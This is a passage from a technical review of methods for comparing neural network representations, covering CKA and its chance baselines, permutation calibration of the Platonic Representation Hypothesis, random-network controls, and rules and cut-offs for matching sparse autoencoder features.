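| Seed and layer | probe on question answering | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Seed and deleted components | probe on film reviews | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | sentence pairs with misleading word overlap | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
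| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | sentence pairs with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

Procrustes was the most consistent measure, though none did well on the last task. The results in the third row also make the first simple test less convincing, because accuracy on the misleading sentence pairs varied from 0 to nearly 60% between fine-tuning seeds. Some of PWCCA's sensitivity to seeds therefore reflected real differences in behaviour.

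A larger benchmark, *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), found no single best measure. It ran 24 measures through six tests, using 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two tests check whether similarity tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether a measure can separate groups of models trained on different labels, misleading shortcuts or altered inputs. The last checks whether layers further apart in a network score as less similar. Averaged over all the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs. The best choice for vision was Jaccard similarity, a relative of mKNN that divides the number of neighbours two sets share by the total number of distinct neighbours across both.

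These rankings hide a lot of variation. In the shortcut test, a measure scores 1 if its similarity is higher for every pair of models from the same group than for every pair from different groups. CKA scored 1.00 for the image classifier ResNet18 but 0.38 for BERT, where the three neighbour-based measures scored 0.64. Even in language, where CKA ranked first, its correlation with differences in BERT's accuracy on film reviews was −0.06.

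Changing how the data is prepared can matter as much as changing the measure. Two of the 24 measures are versions of Procrustes that differ only in whether the researcher first scales each set of activations to the same overall size. When the task was to separate BERT models by how random their training labels had been, the version with scaling scored 0.49 and the version without it scored 0.86. The version with scaling did better at predicting differences in the outputs of a graph network, with a correlation of 0.63 compared with −0.18. A paper that reports only "Procrustes distance" therefore leaves out a choice that could change its conclusion.

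For language models, Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or a related measure, distance correlation. But they tested the measures only on classification tasks and, except in the test of layer order, only on final hidden layers, so their ranking is weak guidance for comparing the middle layers of a model trained to generate text.

### The case for CKA and the case against it

CKA is good at recognising which representations correspond. In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues found that it matched corresponding layers of separately trained networks better than CCA, SVCCA or PWCCA did. *Feature Structure Distillation with Centered Kernel Alignment in BERT Transferring* (2022) gives this result as a reason for using CKA. In *System Identification of Neural Systems* (2023), Han, Poggio and Cheung tried a harder test, which was whether each measure could be used to identify which of six vision architectures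 had produced a set of target activations. CKA gave the right architecture the highest score for every target, though some wrong ones came close. Linear regression gave a wrong architecture the highest score for several layers, and in one case would have led a researcher to infer feedback connections in ResNet18, which has none.

CKA's insensitivity to low-variance directions can also be an advantage. *POUR* (2025) defends CKA by proving that slightly uneven stretching of a representation changes the score only slightly. Minor differences in scale between seeds therefore have little effect, whereas CCA can give a noisy direction as much weight as an important one.

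The main objection to CKA is that it can change a great deal when a network's behaviour does not. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, explained why it is sensitive to outliers and to changes that leave classes just as easy to separate with a straight boundary. For example, if the activations for 10,000 inputs vary equally in 100 directions, and those for one input are moved further and further from the rest, the CKA between the original and altered activations falls from 1 towards 0.001. A linear classifier's answers do not change if the moved activations stay on the same side of its boundary. Outliers can also inflate CKA, which approaches 1 for two otherwise unrelated networks if both place the same input far enough from all the others.

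Davari and colleagues also modified the representations in several layers to produce CKA scores that they had specified in advance. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), this barely changed the networks' behaviour. Davari and colleagues concluded that researchers should be cautious with any measure that compares activations. Their manipulation shows that CKA scores can change while behaviour stays almost the same, but not how often the two diverge in ordinary training. The tests by Ding's and Klabunde's teams are better evidence on that question, and they show a moderate and uneven relationship between CKA and behaviour.

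### Exact alignment with a low CKA

Two networks can have identical features and still score low on CKA. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, give an example with two unrelated features. Network A has M neurons that carry the first feature and one that carries the second, while network B has one neuron for the first and M for the second. Each network divides its outgoing weights among the copies, so both pass the same result to the next layer, and an invertible linear map turns one set of activations into the other. But M copies of a feature have M times its variance, which gives:

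CKA = 2M / (M² + 1)

The CKA score is 1 with no duplication, 0.8 with two copies and 0.20 with ten, and approaches zero as the number of copies, M, grows. With ten copies, the Procrustes similarity is 0.57, while CCA still finds two perfect correlations. A low CKA therefore does not rule out shared features, because two networks may differ only in how many neurons carry each one. Yamins and Nayebi propose counting each distinct feature once before computing CKA, and prove that, under their assumptions, exactly aligned networks then score 1.

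Training can produce a similar mismatch. Shi and colleagues studied linear autoencoders, in which the decoder can undo any invertible change to the hidden layer, much as in the two-layer networks that Braun and colleagues analysed. Under an idealised form of gradient descent, the random starting point determines which of the equally good solutions the network reaches, so two runs almost surely have a CKA below 1. More training data does not fix this. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, fixes it because all the best solutions then have the same distances between inputs in the hidden layer. The theorem covers only this simple model, and several of its predictions failed when Shi and colleagues tested them on other trained networks.

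In practice, different measures still tend to agree. One of two explanations Yamins and Nayebi offer is that RSA and CKA both depend on how strongly each feature varies and how many neurons carry it, so a change in either usually affects both scores. They cite a study by Soni and colleagues that compared many models with brain recordings and found a correlation of 0.64 between RSA and CKA scores across the models. Scores from ridge regression (a penalised linear regression) correlated at 0.73 with RSA and 0.67 with CKA. A correlation of 0.64 means that one score accounts for only about 41% of the variance in the other, so two measures can still rank models differently.

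The other explanation is a theorem about networks that solve hard tasks and have no redundant neurons. If a linear map relates two such networks both before and after a ReLU, it must line up the points at which individual neurons switch on, which forces the neurons to match. A loose measure and a strict one should then lead to the same conclusion. Yamins and Nayebi suggest that the search for the right measure is therefore "a bit moot", but this goes too far for studies of universality. They leave open whether real networks have redundant neurons, and the duplication example shows what can happen when they do. The theorem also does not imply that neurons match in a transformer's residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer, which is where many SAE studies take their activations.

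Yamins and Nayebi also prove that if linear CKA is close enough to 1, a rotation and a change of scale will map one set of activations closely onto the other, so linear regression will also predict one from the other well. A CKA of 0.91 may not be close enough, since the Procrustes similarity in the eleven-direction example was only 0.5. Good linear prediction does not guarantee a CKA near 1, as the duplicated features show.

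### Choosing from the claim

To choose a measure, start by listing the differences between two networks that would leave the claim true. Those differences should not change the score, while any difference that would make the claim false should lower it. For the five claims that "sharing features" can stand for, this gives:

- **Same units:** Only the order of the neurons may differ, so use an alignment that allows reordering and nothing else.
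- **Same feature directions:** No whole-layer score is enough. The two four-dimensional dictionaries described earlier are rotations of each other, so CKA, CCA and Procrustes similarity would all be 1 even though no features match at a cut-off of 0.7. This claim requires matching features one by one.
- **Same span:** Any invertible linear map is harmless, so use CCA or linear regression in both directions.
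- **Same neighbourhoods:** Use mKNN, with k chosen to suit how local the claim is. If the claim is about the order of all distances, use rank-based RSA. If it is about the distances themselves, use Procrustes, or linear CKA when only the dominant directions matter.
- **Same algorithm:** Similar activations are not enough, so intervene on the networks. One option is model stitching, which feeds one network's early layers into another's later layers through a small trained connection and checks whether the combination still works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that CKA could differ considerably from the similarity inferred this way.

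Researchers can check their choice of measure before looking at any real scores by constructing two pairs of activations, one for which their claim is true and one for which it is false. For the claim "these networks share most of their directions", the eleven-direction example is a false case. Linear CKA fails the check because it scores this example 0.91, while mean CCA passes with a score of 0.09. If several measures pass, researchers can't choose between them from the claim's wording, and each belongs in the analysis as a separate specification.

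## Finding the score that chance alone would give

A similarity score means little without its null baseline, which can be far above zero. Two tables of independent random numbers, each with 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons, have a linear CKA of about 0.5. With 4,096 neurons each and the same number of inputs, it is about 0.8. A CKA of 0.6 between two real layers could therefore indicate a substantial relationship or none at all, depending on the layers and the number of inputs.

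### Why wider layers score higher

Suppose X and Y are independent tables of activations, each with n inputs and d neurons. Suppose also that the data are isotropic, meaning they vary equally in every direction, and that each activation has mean 0 and variance 1. Linear CKA is ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), and we can estimate the numerator and denominator separately.

XᵀY has d² entries, one for each pair of neurons. Each entry is a sum of n random products. The sum averages zero, but its square averages n, so the numerator is about nd². In XᵀX, each of the d diagonal entries is about n, and their squares add up to n²d. The off-diagonal entries are chance sums again and add roughly another nd². This makes ‖XᵀX‖² about nd(n + d), and ‖YᵀY‖² is the same, which gives:

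CKA ≈ nd² / (nd(n + d)) = d / (n + d)

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) quotes a more general approximation for layers of different widths, which agrees almost exactly with this one when the widths are equal. Adding inputs lowers the chance score, which is only 0.04 with 4,096 neurons and 100,000 inputs.

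Width also inflates the score when two layers do share something. Suppose the true CKA, the value we would measure with unlimited inputs, is 0.25. If the layers are otherwise isotropic, the same calculation gives an expected score of (0.25n + d) / (n + d). With n = 1,024 inputs, that is 0.625 for d = 1,024 neurons and 0.85 for d = 4,096. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) proved in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that in this setting the measured score approaches 1 as the layers get wider, whatever the true value.

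Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) does not have this problem. If two networks are unrelated, each of the other n − 1 inputs is equally likely to be among an input's k neighbours in the second network, so the expected overlap is k/(n − 1) regardless of layer width. For k = 10 and n = 1,024, that is about 0.01. Gröger and colleagues tested other measures on random data and found that RSA stayed near zero, mean CCA peaked when d was close to n, and PWCCA approached its maximum once d exceeded n.

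Real layers are far from isotropic, so their chance scores are usually lower than d/(n + d). Shi and colleagues give an exact formula for the average linear CKA over all ways of shuffling one network's inputs:

chance CKA = √(PRˣ × PRʸ) / (n − 1)

PR is the participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension. It is 1 if all of a layer's variance lies in one direction and r if the variance is spread equally over r directions. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model has 4,096 dimensions, but the highest participation ratio of any of its layers was about 167. If that layer were compared with another layer with the same ratio on 1,024 inputs, the chance score would be 167/1,023, or about 0.16, not 0.8. Researchers should therefore calculate the baseline from the actual activations.

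### Searching many pairs of layers

Researchers seldom know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so many compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. This favours deeper networks, because the highest of many chance scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few. Comparing two ten-layer networks gives 100 scores, and comparing two 32-layer networks gives 1,024. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean for the ten-layer networks and about 3.2 for the 32-layer networks.

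However, scores from neighbouring layers are not independent, so the number of layer pairs may matter less than this suggests. Across 136 pairs of vision and language models, Shi and colleagues found that searching all the layers raised the average chance score by only 0.00006 above that of the single pair of layers with the highest baseline. A search inflates the score mainly because it includes the layers with the highest effective dimension. The remedy in either case is to include the search in the baseline.

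### Permutation calibration

Gröger and colleagues estimate the baseline by shuffling inputs, a method that works for any similarity measure. When the reported score is the highest over all pairs of layers, the procedure is:

1. Score every pair of layers with the inputs correctly matched, and record the highest score, T.
2. Shuffle the inputs of the second network, so that a photograph of a bridge might now line up with the caption of a dog. Use the same shuffle for all of that network's layers.
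3. Score every pair of layers again and record the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new shuffles, K times in all. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200.
5. Sort the K shuffled maxima together with T. The threshold τ is the value in position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up, where α is the accepted rate of false positives. With K = 200 and α = 0.05, this is the 191st of 201 values.
6. Calculate the calibrated score, which is (T − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if T is below τ.

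The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled maxima at least as high as T) / (K + 1). For a single pair of layers chosen in advance, the same steps apply without the search.

Shuffling leaves each network's activations as they were and breaks only the correspondence between them, so the baseline reflects the width, variance and outliers of both layers. In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, the raw scores at the two widths were 0.625 and 0.85, and the average chance scores were 0.5 and 0.8. If we use these averages as τ, the calibrated score is 0.25 at both widths. The actual threshold is slightly higher than the average, so the calibrated score would be slightly lower.

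The null has to repeat the search because the best real score should be compared with the best score from each shuffle. If a researcher instead tested each of 100 independent pairs of layers at the 5% level and reported the best one, the probability that at least one pair passed would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%, even for unrelated networks. The same applies to any other selection, so a researcher who tries five values of k and reports the best should try all five on every shuffle. Using the same shuffle for all layers preserves the similarity between neighbouring layers, so the shuffled search has as many effectively independent attempts as the real one.

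A score above the threshold rules out width, sample size or the search alone as the explanation. It does not identify what the networks have in common, which could be something as trivial as sensitivity to caption length. The test assumes that the inputs are exchangeable. If many inputs come from the same document, researchers should restrict the shuffles to preserve this grouping, for example by moving whole documents.

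### Debiased CKA

The width effect can also be removed from the formula itself. In CKA's tables of dot products, K and L, the diagonal entries compare each input with itself. These entries are large in both tables whether or not the networks are related. When d is much larger than n they dominate, which pushes CKA towards 1. Debiased CKA leaves them out and replaces the numerator with an unbiased estimate:

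H(K, L) = [Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + (Σ Kᵢⱼ)(Σ Lᵢⱼ) / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ kᵢlᵢ / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))

debiased CKA = H(K, L) / √(H(K, K) × H(L, L))

All sums exclude the diagonal, and kᵢ and lᵢ are the sums of row i in each table. Shi and colleagues show that the average score over all shuffles is exactly zero, with a standard deviation of √(2/(n(n − 3))), or 0.0014 for n = 1,024 inputs. Unlike ordinary CKA, the debiased version can be slightly negative.

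Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers with recordings of people's brains, made using functional MRI and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. Ordinary CKA between the classifiers and the MEG recordings was the same whether or not the recordings were shuffled, so it gave no evidence that the classifiers and brains responded alike to the same images. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled recordings and for the unshuffled MEG recordings. It was slightly positive only for the unshuffled MRI recordings.

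Debiased CKA corrects the score for a single pair of layers, so a researcher who reports the highest of many debiased scores still needs a null distribution built by repeating the same search.

### The Platonic hypothesis after calibration

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, arguing that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained with different objectives or on different kinds of data, such as images and text. Their evidence included a comparison of vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The vision models received the images, and the language models received the captions. Stronger language models tended to score as more similar to the vision models.

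Stronger language models are usually also wider and deeper, so chance scores could have produced some of this trend. Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with calibration on 204 pairs, made up of 12 language models and 17 vision models. They then correlated the similarity scores with the language models' performance ranking:

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
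|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues concluded that the evidence for global convergence largely disappears while the evidence for local convergence remains. They also tried kernel CKA with a very narrow width, which depends on the exact distances between close neighbours. After calibration, many pairs of models scored no higher than chance. The models seem to place the same inputs close together, but not at the same distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks are converging on "shared local neighborhood relationships".

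They describe this as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, which implies it. They also caution that a lack of calibrated evidence for global convergence does not prove that no such convergence exists. The table supports this caution, because a correlation of 0.45 is weaker than 0.86 but is still a trend. All 204 pairs also scored significantly above chance on both kinds of measure, so the dispute is about whether similarity grows as models improve, not whether it exists.

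### How local is the agreement?

With 1,024 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of the set, but they may not be very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a car. In a small collection, a vision model and a language model may both pick the only other car as its neighbour. In a large one, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while the language model may pick a caption about the same make.

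Koepke and colleagues tested this by enlarging the collection while keeping k at 10. The mKNN score between the vision model DINOv2 and a language model, OpenLLaMA, fell from 0.135 with 1,024 image–caption pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of models from the same modality kept scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so adding inputs does not automatically produce such a fall. When they instead increased k in proportion, to 1% of the collection, the score for DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA remained stable. With a million inputs, stronger language models no longer tended to score higher when k was 10, but they did when k was 1% of the collection.

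Comparing these results with chance does not settle what they mean. With 15 million inputs, the chance score for k = 10 is below one in a million, so a score of 0.008 is thousands of times higher than chance. But at that score, the two models still disagree about more than 99% of neighbours. Shi and colleagues found that mKNN depends mostly on the ratio of k to n, with scores for k = 10 and k = 100 within 4% of each other at the same ratio. A claim about shared neighbourhoods should therefore state this ratio. The evidence from 1,024 inputs supports agreement on broad categories, a weaker claim than the word "local" suggests.

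### Has global convergence really disappeared?

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues object that the comparison of mKNN with CKA changed two things at once, because mKNN is local and ignores distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, they used the overlap between minimum spanning trees as a global measure that ignores distances. With the same calibration, this overlap also rose as models became more capable. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on distances.

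Neither half of this conclusion is secure, because tree overlap mostly reflects agreement on nearest neighbours and the test of distances is very strict. You et al. multiply each shared link by exp(−|log r|/t), where r is the ratio of its lengths in the two networks after normalisation and t is a tolerance. At their "moderate" tolerance of 0.01, a 1% difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.37 and a 10% difference to less than 0.0001, so two networks could agree closely on distances and still score near zero.

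Shi and colleagues object that calibration can compare the highest score from one layer with a threshold set by another. In the BLOOMZ family of language models, the highest CKA mostly came from late layers, but the threshold usually reflected the first two layers, which had the highest effective dimension. Calibration therefore lowered the scores of larger models more, because of layers that had not produced those scores, and the correlation between CKA and model size fell from 0.89 to −0.02. The correlation returned to 0.89 when Shi and colleagues searched only the second half of each language model and subtracted the average chance score.

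This explanation does not cover every case. In the LLaMA-1 family, the highest score and the threshold both came from late layers, and calibration changed the score's correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Between the 7-billion and 30-billion-parameter models, the raw score at those layers rose by 0.014, less than the threshold's rise of 0.033. But when Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at either the middle or the end of each model, calibrated CKA increased with size in all four families they tested. Two of the families had only three sizes, so these correlations are weak evidence about any one family. Together, they show that the direction of the trend can depend on how researchers choose layers.

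How the activations are prepared also matters. Huh and colleagues clipped extreme values before comparing networks. After Shi and colleagues subtracted the average chance score, the correlation between CKA at the middle layer of BLOOMZ models and model size was 0.70 with clipping and −1.00 without it. The correlation for mKNN also reversed, from 0.84 to −0.92, so even the local trend depends on clipping.

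Shi and colleagues also ran a preregistered test of the Aristotelian pattern on 136 pairs of models. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ranking only from 0.49 to 0.43, while the correlation for mKNN stayed at 0.52. The pattern was absent by the rule they had fixed beforehand. After they added more models, the estimated decline was 0.10 larger for CKA than for mKNN, with a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.24, compared with 0.40 in the original study. Their set did not include the largest LLaMA-1 model, and they could not identify the source of the discrepancy. They also could not reproduce the collapse in debiased CKA, whose correlation changed only from 0.37 to 0.36. We would expect little change, because the chance score of debiased CKA is already zero.

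Global convergence therefore remains an open question. The case for convergence on coarse neighbourhoods is stronger, partly because mKNN has the same chance score for every pair of layers, so calibration can do little to create or remove a trend.

### Networks with random weights

Shuffling destroys every relationship between two networks, including any that comes from the inputs. Two untrained networks might both place similar sentences close together because the sentences contain the same words. Gröger and colleagues found no calibrated similarity between random networks that received the same random noise, but text and photographs have much more structure than noise. Researchers can run the same analysis on networks with random weights to find out how much of a result depends on training.

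Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this for sparse autoencoders. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each model:

- the model at initialization, before any training;
- the trained model with every weight replaced by random noise that had the same mean and variance as the original weight matrix;
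- the same, except that the model kept its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input and output.

A further control gave the trained model a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so the input carried no consistent information about the text.

To test whether the features were interpretable, they sampled 100 from each SAE and had another language model write an explanation of each one from the texts that activated it most. They then gave the language model texts with some tokens marked and had it use the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens activated the feature. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features from the trained and random versions scored similarly, while features from the control scored near chance.

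This is probably because a random network still passes on information about which token it received. An SAE can recover a feature that fires on one particular word, and such a feature is easy to explain. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, as we would expect if later features are more abstract. In the random versions it was generally lower and did not increase in this way, but the explanation scores did not reflect this difference.

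A plausible explanation is therefore not enough to show that a model learned the feature during training. Trained models may still have learned features that random networks lack. The result also varies with the model and the data. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models scored relatively low, and in earlier work on transformers trained on chess games, SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts are already sparse, with most words appearing only rarely.

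The equivalent control for a universality claim is to run the entire comparison on two random networks, in addition to any test with random pairings of features. If the random networks share as many features as the trained ones, the match rate is not evidence that training leads to the same features. A higher rate for trained networks would suggest that training contributes, but the additional matches could come from a general tendency of neural networks or from learning from the same text.

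The type of random network is also an analysis choice. Heap and colleagues found that, on several measures of SAE quality, models with re-randomized weights were closer to the trained model than models at initialization were, perhaps because re-randomizing kept the scale of the trained weights. Researchers who used only the initial weights as their control could therefore attribute a difference to learning when it comes partly from the scale of the weights.

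## Matching features and setting the cut-off for a match

Whole-layer scores cannot show that two networks share individual features, so researchers test this by pairing the features of one dictionary with those of another and deciding which pairs are similar enough to count as the same feature. They have to choose a pairing rule, a similarity measure and a cut-off.

### Rules for pairing features

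Researchers can compare two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model by the cosine similarity between their decoder directions. Nearest-neighbour matching gives each feature in dictionary A the most similar feature in dictionary B, so several features in A can share a partner. Hungarian matching gives every feature a different partner and chooses the pairs that maximise total similarity. Mutual nearest-neighbour matching keeps a pair only if each feature is the other's nearest neighbour. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) also uses a stricter rule, exclusive matching, which keeps a pair only if it passes the cut-off and neither feature has another partner that passes.

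These rules can give very different results. Suppose each dictionary has two features and all four lie in one plane. A₁ points at 35° and A₂ at 90°, while B₁ points at 60° and B₂ at 0°. The cosines are 0.91 between A₁ and B₁, 0.82 between A₁ and B₂, 0.87 between A₂ and B₁, and 0 between A₂ and B₂.

| Rule | Pairs | Share of A matched at 0.7 | Share of A matched at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | A₁–B₁, A₂–B₁ | 100% | 50% |
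| Hungarian | A₁–B₂, A₂–B₁ | 100% | 0% |
| Mutual nearest neighbour | A₁–B₁ | 50% | 50% |
| Exclusive | none at 0.7, A₁–B₁ at 0.9 | 0% | 50% |

Hungarian matching leaves out the best pair because the other two pairs have a higher total. Exclusive matching produces more matches at the higher cut-off because the competing partners fall below it.

Such conflicts seem to be rare in real dictionaries of equal size. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Of the features matched by either nearest-neighbour or Hungarian matching, 97.8% were matched by both. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, also found that the two rules matched essentially the same share of features, because most features' Hungarian partners were also their nearest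 neighbours. Even exclusive matching made little difference when Peng and colleagues compared SAEs trained on different collections of text. It matched between 25% and 57% of features, depending on the collections, compared with 26% to 59% under an ordinary one-to-one rule.

The matching rule matters more when the dictionaries differ in size, because one-to-one matching always leaves some features in the larger one unmatched, whereas nearest-neighbour matching could match them all.

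### Comparing directions or activations

The cosine between two directions is meaningful only if both are in the same coordinates, and separately trained models generally don't share coordinates. Suppose model B is a copy of model A with its first two neurons swapped. A feature that points along (1, 0) in A points along (0, 1) in B, so the cosine is 0 even though the feature is the same. If the models have different numbers of neurons, the cosine is undefined.

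For separate models, researchers can instead run both on the same inputs and correlate the features' activations:

r = Σ(aₙ − ā)(bₙ − b̄) / √(Σ(aₙ − ā)² × Σ(bₙ − b̄)²)

Here aₙ and bₙ are the strengths of the two features on input n, and ā and b̄ are their averages. Correlation works for any pair of models, but the result depends on which inputs the researcher uses. It also takes a lot of computation, because two dictionaries of 131,072 features each have about 17 billion possible pairs. Peng and colleagues used rough estimates to pick a few dozen candidates for each feature and calculated exact correlations only for those, so their method can miss some matches.

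Within a single model, features can be compared by decoder direction or by activations, and the two measures can disagree. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out that a high decoder cosine does not show that two features are active on the same tokens. Features that are active together can also point in different directions. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) found that, in models that place images and text in one shared space, image and text features with more strongly correlated activations tended to point in more similar directions, but did not generally point the same way.

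A cut-off of 0.7 also means something different for each measure. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46°. For activations, suppose two features each fire at a constant strength, one on 1% of tokens and the other on half of those tokens and nowhere else. Their correlation is 0.71, so they count as a match even though the second does not fire on half of the first one's tokens.

Matching features by activation instead of direction reversed one of Peng and colleagues' comparisons between models. They trained SAEs of increasing size on two text-embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron, and measured the share of features in a dictionary of 4,096 that had a match in every larger dictionary at a cut-off of 0.7. The share was 72.6% for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron when they matched features by direction, but 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron when they matched by activation. Both results support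 the claim that most features persist as dictionaries grow, but which model has more persistent features depends on the matching method.

Other rankings stay the same when the matching method changes. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared several ways of learning dictionaries from the same image model and ranked them by how consistent their features were across dictionaries trained from three seeds. The ranking on each of three consistency scores was the same whether features were paired by decoder cosine or by their average activation on 50,000 images.

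### The 0.7 convention

Many studies use a cut-off of 0.7 because earlier ones did. Peng and colleagues took it from Paulo and Belrose. Gerasimov and colleagues took it from Leask and colleagues (2025), and *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) took it from Gerasimov and colleagues.

Two papers can both report the share of features that match at a cut-off of 0.7 but measure different quantities. Paulo and Belrose match features twice, once by their decoder directions and once by their encoder directions, which determine what activates them. They count a feature as shared only if it has the same partner both times and both cosines are at least 0.7. Gerasimov and colleagues use only the decoder directions. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* also uses only the decoder directions, but calls a feature stable only if it has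 a match in all the other seeds.

A decoder cosine of 0.7 is far higher than we would expect between random directions. In the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 model, the best match for a random direction among 16,384 others has a cosine of about 0.14. A cut-off of 0.2 would rule out most chance matches, so a cut-off of 0.7 has to be justified by how similar two directions must be to count as the same feature.

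### Mean similarity and the share above a cut-off

Researchers can avoid choosing a cut-off by reporting the mean similarity of the pairs. A common version is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), which Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. For two dictionaries of n features each, it is:

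PW-MCC = (1/n) × max over π of Σ |aᵢ · bπ(i)| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖bπ(i)‖)

Here aᵢ is a decoder direction in one dictionary, and π is a one-to-one matching that pairs it with bπ(i) in the other. The Hungarian algorithm finds the matching with the highest total. Despite its name, the coefficient averages cosines between directions, not correlations between activations. Taking the absolute value makes opposite directions count as identical.

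A mean discards information about how the similarities are distributed. The same PW-MCC of 0.80 can describe two very different pairs of dictionaries:

| Similarities of the pairs | Mean | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% | 0% |
| 75% at 1.0 and 25% at 0.2 | 0.80 | 75% | 75% |

If every pair has a similarity of 0.80, the second dictionary contains an approximate version of every feature but an exact copy of none. In the other case, it contains exact copies of three-quarters of the features and nothing close to the rest. With a cut-off of 0.7, all the features match in the first case and three-quarters match in the second, so the dictionaries in the first case appear to have more in common. With a cut-off of 0.9, three-quarters still match in the second case, but the dictionaries in the first case appear to have nothing in common.

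Song and colleagues reported a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs trained on the language model Pythia-160M. They also sorted the pairs from two training runs by cosine. For 20 pairs in each group, they had a language model write an explanation of each feature and rate how similar the two explanations were, from 1 to 10:

| Cosine of the pair | Number of pairs | Similarity of explanations |
|---|---|---|
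| 0.58 to 1.00 | 13,640 | 8.28 |
| 0.34 to 0.58 | 1,423 | 4.12 |
| 0.19 to 0.34 | 975 | 3.27 |
| 0.11 to 0.19 | 311 | 2.19 |
| 0.07 to 0.11 | 34 | 1.71 |

Of the 16,383 pairs, 83% are above 0.58 and 92% are above 0.34, so the dictionaries resemble the mixture of good and bad matches more than the case where every pair is at 0.80. If the mean of all the pairs is 0.80, the share above 0.7 could still be anywhere from about 48% to 83%.

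The ratings support a cut-off above 0.58, because pairs just below that level usually had dissimilar explanations. They do not show whether 0.7 is better than 0.6 or 0.9, since all pairs from 0.58 to 1.00 are in one group.

In a study of a model that writes chemical formulas, depth also appeared to matter less when measured by mean similarity than by the share of features above a cut-off. Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025), in *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, trained SAEs of several sizes on each layer and matched each feature in a smaller dictionary to its nearest neighbour in a larger one. In an early layer, the mean cosine similarity was 0.94 and more than 80% of features had a match above 0.9. In deeper layers, the mean was still about 0.90, but only 55–65% of features had a match above 0.9.

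### Moving the cut-off

Raising the cut-off lowers the share of matched pairs by the share of pairs whose similarity lies between the old and new cut-offs.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, provide an example in which many are. They trained SAEs on samples of a model's activations and compared each one with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's test on both encoder and decoder. One type of SAE was the classic ReLU version. The other was BatchTopK, which keeps the largest feature strengths across a batch of inputs instead of a fixed number on each input. With 50 million tokens, they found these shares of matched features:

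| Model and SAE type | Cut-off 0.3 | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 72.8% | 49.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 61.7% | 41.4% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 61.6% | 38.1% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 65.9% | 42.5% | 32.2% |

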